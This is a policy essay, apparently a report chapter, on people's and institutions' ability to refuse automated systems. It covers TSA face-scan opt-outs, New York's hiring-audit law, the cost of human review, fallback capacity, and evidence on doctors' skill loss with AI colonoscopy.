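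The League recruited respondents through its website, social media and newsletters, while telling people about their right to decline. Its respondents probably knew more about that right than most travellers do, so the survey probably understates how many people are unaware of it. The survey may overstate bad treatment, because people with a grievance have more reason to respond. The League also wants the TSA to halt the programme.

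Some travellers faced consequences for declining. Officers set 27 of them aside for extra manual screening, which contributed to one missed flight. Another 23 said officers had given them false information, for example that the scan was mandatory, that declining would put them on a list or that the police would be called. Two-thirds of the 192 people who described their treatment called it negative.

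Miller (2026) was more relaxed in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, telling readers in November 2026 that they could almost certainly opt out without major repercussions. Both accounts can be right, because the consequences depend on the officer, and a traveller with a tight connection can't know in advance how the officer will respond. In Las Vegas, one told a traveller, "That's fine, you just have to tell me," and checked her licence. In San Francisco, an officer berated a traveller and sent them to a colleague, who also lacked the right tool for a manual check. Fetching one took about ten minutes.

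The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* describes the scholar Redmon's argument that travelers' ability to decline often exists only in theory. One reason is that airport signs often use vague terms such as "biometric identity technology" instead of "facial recognition".

Complaints are a poor measure of how often travelers are not offered a choice about facial recognition. A federal privacy board found that 97 complaints to the TSA mentioned facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, very few for a system that photographs millions of people. But the complaint form had no category for facial recognition, and people who think a scan is compulsory have no reason to complain that they weren't offered a choice.

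Declining the photograph also protects less than a traveller might expect. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reported that a company supplying the checkpoint equipment could extract images of passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) quotes the same government audit as finding a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data, though the detailed findings are classified. Only the agency could fix that weakness. Travellers who decline the photograph must still show a document, and a few respondents to the League's survey said officers had scanned theirs.

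### Job applicants in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must publish a yearly independent audit of race and gender bias and notify applicants about the tool. They must let applicants request a human review only if they already offer one or if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. If an employer offers no human review, applicants can refuse the software only by not applying for the job.

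For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required audits and notices as job seekers would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools, and others may have sent notices by email or decided that the law did not cover them.

The law leaves that decision largely to the employer. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no software, considers its software exempt, or is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

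Even specialists have trouble finding the audits. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) found 116 that employers had made public by early November 2024, and reported extensive difficulty identifying and archiving them.

Enforcement depends on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints in the law's first months. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The Comptroller added, in a statement reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), that applicants are often unaware that AI tools are screening them. Those applicants would not know that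 they had grounds to complain.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would lead to more notices, but the law would still not require employers to have a person review an application.

### How few people a right to refuse can reach

A right to refuse can be open to everyone and still help few of the people who want to use it. In an invented example, 1,000 claimants at the benefits office would prefer a person to decide their claims, and the office allows this. Only 200 of them know about the option, and half of those can afford to wait three weeks for a decision that the software would produce overnight. If these 100 claimants apply and the office grants 80% of their requests, 80 of the original 1,000 have their claims decided by a person.

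*1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 80*

The office can truthfully report that it grants four in five requests, although 92% of the people who wanted a human did not get one. Granting every request would help only 20 more people. Telling every claimant about the option would help 320 more, if the newly informed were able to wait as often as the others and the office kept up with the extra requests.

For the 920 others, the right to a human decision is only formal. It is also unequal because, unlike those with savings, claimants with rent due on Friday cannot wait three weeks. The office could shorten the wait, or pay a provisional benefit until the caseworker decides.

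Refusing a scan is also harder when few people do it, because the person who declines stands out and an officer may wonder what she is hiding. Declining would look more ordinary if officers offered everyone the choice.

### The cost of offering everyone a human

Offering a human alternative to everyone could be very expensive. Suppose the benefits office has 20 caseworkers who each close 90 claims a day with the software, 1,800 in total, and deciding a claim by hand takes 30 minutes. If 2% of claimants ask for a person, the office needs 15 extra hours of work a day, or two more caseworkers. If half ask, it needs 50 more caseworkers. Taxpayers would pay for the new staff, or, if the office did not hire, other claimants would wait longer.

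The human decision may also be worse. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals working without AI chose no better than chance, and some groups favoured applicants by gender or nationality. *Null Compliance* points out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers. An applicant who refuses the software therefore knows nothing about how accurate or fair the human reviewer will be.

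These are good reasons not to require a human for every transaction, but weaker reasons to offer no human at all, because an agency can limit human decisions to the cases where they matter most. The benefits office could have a person decide before it stops a benefit, and let anyone whom the software serves badly ask for a human decision at any stage. At airports, the people served badly might include transgender travellers who no longer resemble their documents. In a 2022 survey of transgender Americans cited by Buolamwini and colleagues, 59% of those with identity documents said that none listed the gender they wanted.

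Cost does not excuse failing to tell people they can refuse, because a TSA officer could explain in one sentence that the photograph is optional. If so many travellers then declined that the queues became unmanageable, this would show that much of the earlier apparent consent came from travellers not knowing they could refuse.

### What an office needs to work without its software

Institutions face a different difficulty in refusing. The benefits office's contract may let it drop the software on 30 days' notice, but the office may be unable to pay anyone on day 31. Its ability to work without the software depends on five things, which a manager could check in roughly the following order.

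1. **Staff numbers.** At 30 minutes per claim, 20 caseworkers can decide 300 claims a day by hand. The office handles 1,800, so doing all the same work would take 120 caseworkers. But if 300 of the daily claims are new applications and the other 1,500 are routine reviews of existing benefits, the present staff can decide the new ones and postpone the reviews. The office can then survive a short interruption, though postponed reviews mean that some overpayments continue.
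2. **Skill.** If half the caseworkers joined after the software arrived and have never decided a claim alone, the office can handle perhaps 150 new applications a day. The experienced half would also have to train the others, which would lower the figure further.
3. **Records.** Caseworkers need the documents and the reasons for earlier decisions. If the files contain only scores, staff will have to ask claimants for their evidence again.
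4. **Contract terms.** The office needs its data in a form that other software can read, a long enough notice period and the supplier's help during the change. It also needs to know what access the supplier has.
5. **Alternative suppliers.** A second company can replace the first only if it can take over the data and adapt to local benefit rules in time. Two products built on the same underlying AI model may also fail together, so having two brand names to choose from does not guarantee a real alternative.

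A shortage in one area can make strength in another useless. For example, twenty skilled caseworkers can do little without access to the files.

Even wealthy governments can have gaps in what they know about their AI tools. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city says its latest annual list contains a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, wider use or both. It can't plan to replace a tool that an agency forgot to list. The TSA's contract management had a similar weakness. The TSA didn't know what its supplier could extract, and an agency can't be sure of getting all its data back if it doesn't know what the supplier holds.

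### Why fallback capacity is easy to neglect

Keeping staff who can do the work by hand costs money every month but helps only when the software fails or has to be removed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a related problem for firms that sell AI-assisted professional work. Clients can't tell from the finished work whether a firm still employs people who could rescue the work if the AI failed, so they won't pay extra for such staff unless the firm can prove it has them.

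One possible proof is a promise to pay the client if the work fails. Let *v* be the client's loss and *θ* the probability that the client can prove the failure. The promised payment *L* makes up for the loss on average only if

*θ·L ≥ v*, or *L ≥ v/θ*

If the loss is $100,000 and the client can prove only half of all failures, the firm has to promise $200,000. It must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of twice the actual loss. Where courts award only compensation, the enforceable promise is only $100,000, which doesn't cover the client's risk. A client who checks the work with the same AI model that produced it will miss some of the errors, which lowers *θ* and raises the payment needed.

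Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from market data. Bauer also knows of no court that has accepted preserving professional skill as a reason to enforce a larger payment. The model is most useful for explaining why a buyer should not expect a contract to include fallback capacity unless somebody insists on it.

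A public agency can check its own capacity more directly by switching the software off for a day, without telling staff the date in advance. It can then count how many claims they decide and how many of those decisions are right. The test would also reveal missing files and forgotten passwords. It should exclude urgent claims. A day is too short to show how tired staff would be after a month without the software.

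### Skill loss among doctors who use AI

The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

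A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. After the introduction, the doctors used AI in some examinations, but the study counted only those without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

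The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the kinds of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal and reports that a search found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

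A later trial in Norway was more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more, a measure that does not need laboratory confirmation.

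| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more growths while using the AI, but experienced doctors did not. Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. The AI may not have changed how experienced doctors worked very much, since it did not improve their results, in which case using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

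The trial does not rule out skill loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors is consistent with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and they had also gained up to two years of practice, which could have hidden a decline. Six of the 13 doctors found growths less often at the end than at the start, five found them more often, and two about as often.

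The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish study is closer to a sudden outage, and the Norwegian trial to a planned withdrawal. If both findings are right, a hospital could expect worse results in the first days of an outage but could recover if it gave up the software for good.

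Another concern is that doctors who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that others could lose. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six Polish doctors, found that those who had trained with AI got better results in their later work. With only six doctors, a difference in talent could easily explain that result.

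The evidence therefore does not support the broad claim in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* that in many cases overseers could no longer do the work without AI. The article offers no measurements of people working unaided. Its reasoning is still plausible, and resembles Bainbridge's point about operators who get too little practice. In the article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become less able to notice what a contract has left out.

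Finding a growth on a screen is also a different skill from deciding a benefit claim, which depends more on knowing rules and questioning people. Rules change, so a caseworker who last decided a claim by hand four years ago might confidently apply old ones. The article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots practice flying without the autopilot. One day a month would take about a twentieth of each caseworker's working time.

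People who decline a system can provide some of this practice. When a traveller refuses a face scan, a TSA officer has to check a document by eye. The San Francisco traveller who waited while officers looked for a tool unintentionally tested the checkpoint's ability to work without face scans.

### Public bodies that stopped a system

Four of the systems discussed earlier ended, at least in their original form. In each case the agency had something to fall back on.

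| System | What the agency could use instead |
|---|---|
| Poland's profiling of unemployed people | Counsellors who already interviewed each person |
| Dutch risk model for benefits | Reviewers who already made every decision, and other ways of choosing files |
| England's exam grades | Teachers' predicted grades, which schools had already submitted |
| Australia's income averaging | Evidence of what people had actually earned |

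England's case shows that refusal is easier when an alternative already exists. Ofqual could withdraw its calculated grades four days after the A-level results because it already had a grade from a teacher for every student. Otherwise, it would have had to collect those grades while universities were filling their places. However, using the teachers' grades caused the grade inflation that the formula was meant to prevent.

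Australia could stop averaging partly because it could accept raising fewer debts. No one lost a payment as a result, and an agency can postpone debt recovery much more easily than benefit payments. The department's difficulty was giving up the expected savings, which depended more on budgets and political will than on capacity.

In all four cases, people still did the central work or had recently done it, and courts, a regulator or protesters put pressure on the agency. A system that had replaced the whole workforce ten years earlier would be much harder to stop, even with a court order. All four cases are also successful withdrawals. An agency that wants to drop a system but can't is unlikely to announce it, so nobody can calculate a success rate from public withdrawals.

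Refusing a system before adopting it avoids most of these problems. San Francisco, Boston and the state of Maine have banned or limited the use of facial recognition. A police force that has never relied on a tool has no lost skills to rebuild and no supplier holding its data. But it also gives up any benefit the tool would have brought, which may be a reason to run a small trial while keeping the old procedure in full use.

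### Lower-income states and foreign suppliers

In its chapter on economy and labour, UNESCO's Recommendation describes low- and middle-income countries as more exposed to abuses of market dominance because they may lack infrastructure, trained people and regulation. It also asks companies from countries with ethical standards for AI to respect those standards when exporting to countries without them, though this is voluntary, like the rest of the text.

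New York City could impose duties on local employers but not on software developers based elsewhere, and neither the employers nor their auditors usually had direct access to the supplier's model and training data. A small country that buys from a foreign company is in much the same position, and it may be a less important customer than New York. If the supplier refuses to explain a score, the government can threaten to stop buying from it, but the threat is credible only if the government has an alternative.

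In the United States, a government department's own inspector general discovered what the TSA's supplier could extract. A ministry with no comparable auditor might use similar equipment for years without learning of the risk.

A poorer country can have more fallback capacity than a richer one. A ministry in a poorer country that introduced its software last year may still have paper files and clerks who know the old procedure, while one in a richer country that automated 20 years ago may have neither. Refusal is more difficult when a service never existed without AI. Suppose a rural clinic has no radiologist and relies on foreign software to read chest X-rays. If the government cancels the contract, nobody reads the X-rays, and patients with tuberculosis go untreated. The clinic therefore does not "choose to rely" on AI in the sense used in paragraph 36.

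The government could still reasonably accept the software, because an imperfect reading may be much better than none. It can best protect itself before signing, while the supplier still wants the contract. It could ask for its data in an open format, a year's notice before any withdrawal or price rise, and permission for local researchers to test the system on local patients. Several small countries buying together would have more influence than one buying alone.

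A model that the government can download and run on its own computers would protect the clinic if a supplier switched off its service. But the model would need engineers to maintain it, and they may be as scarce as radiologists. Part of the money saved by using the software could pay to train both engineers and radiologists.
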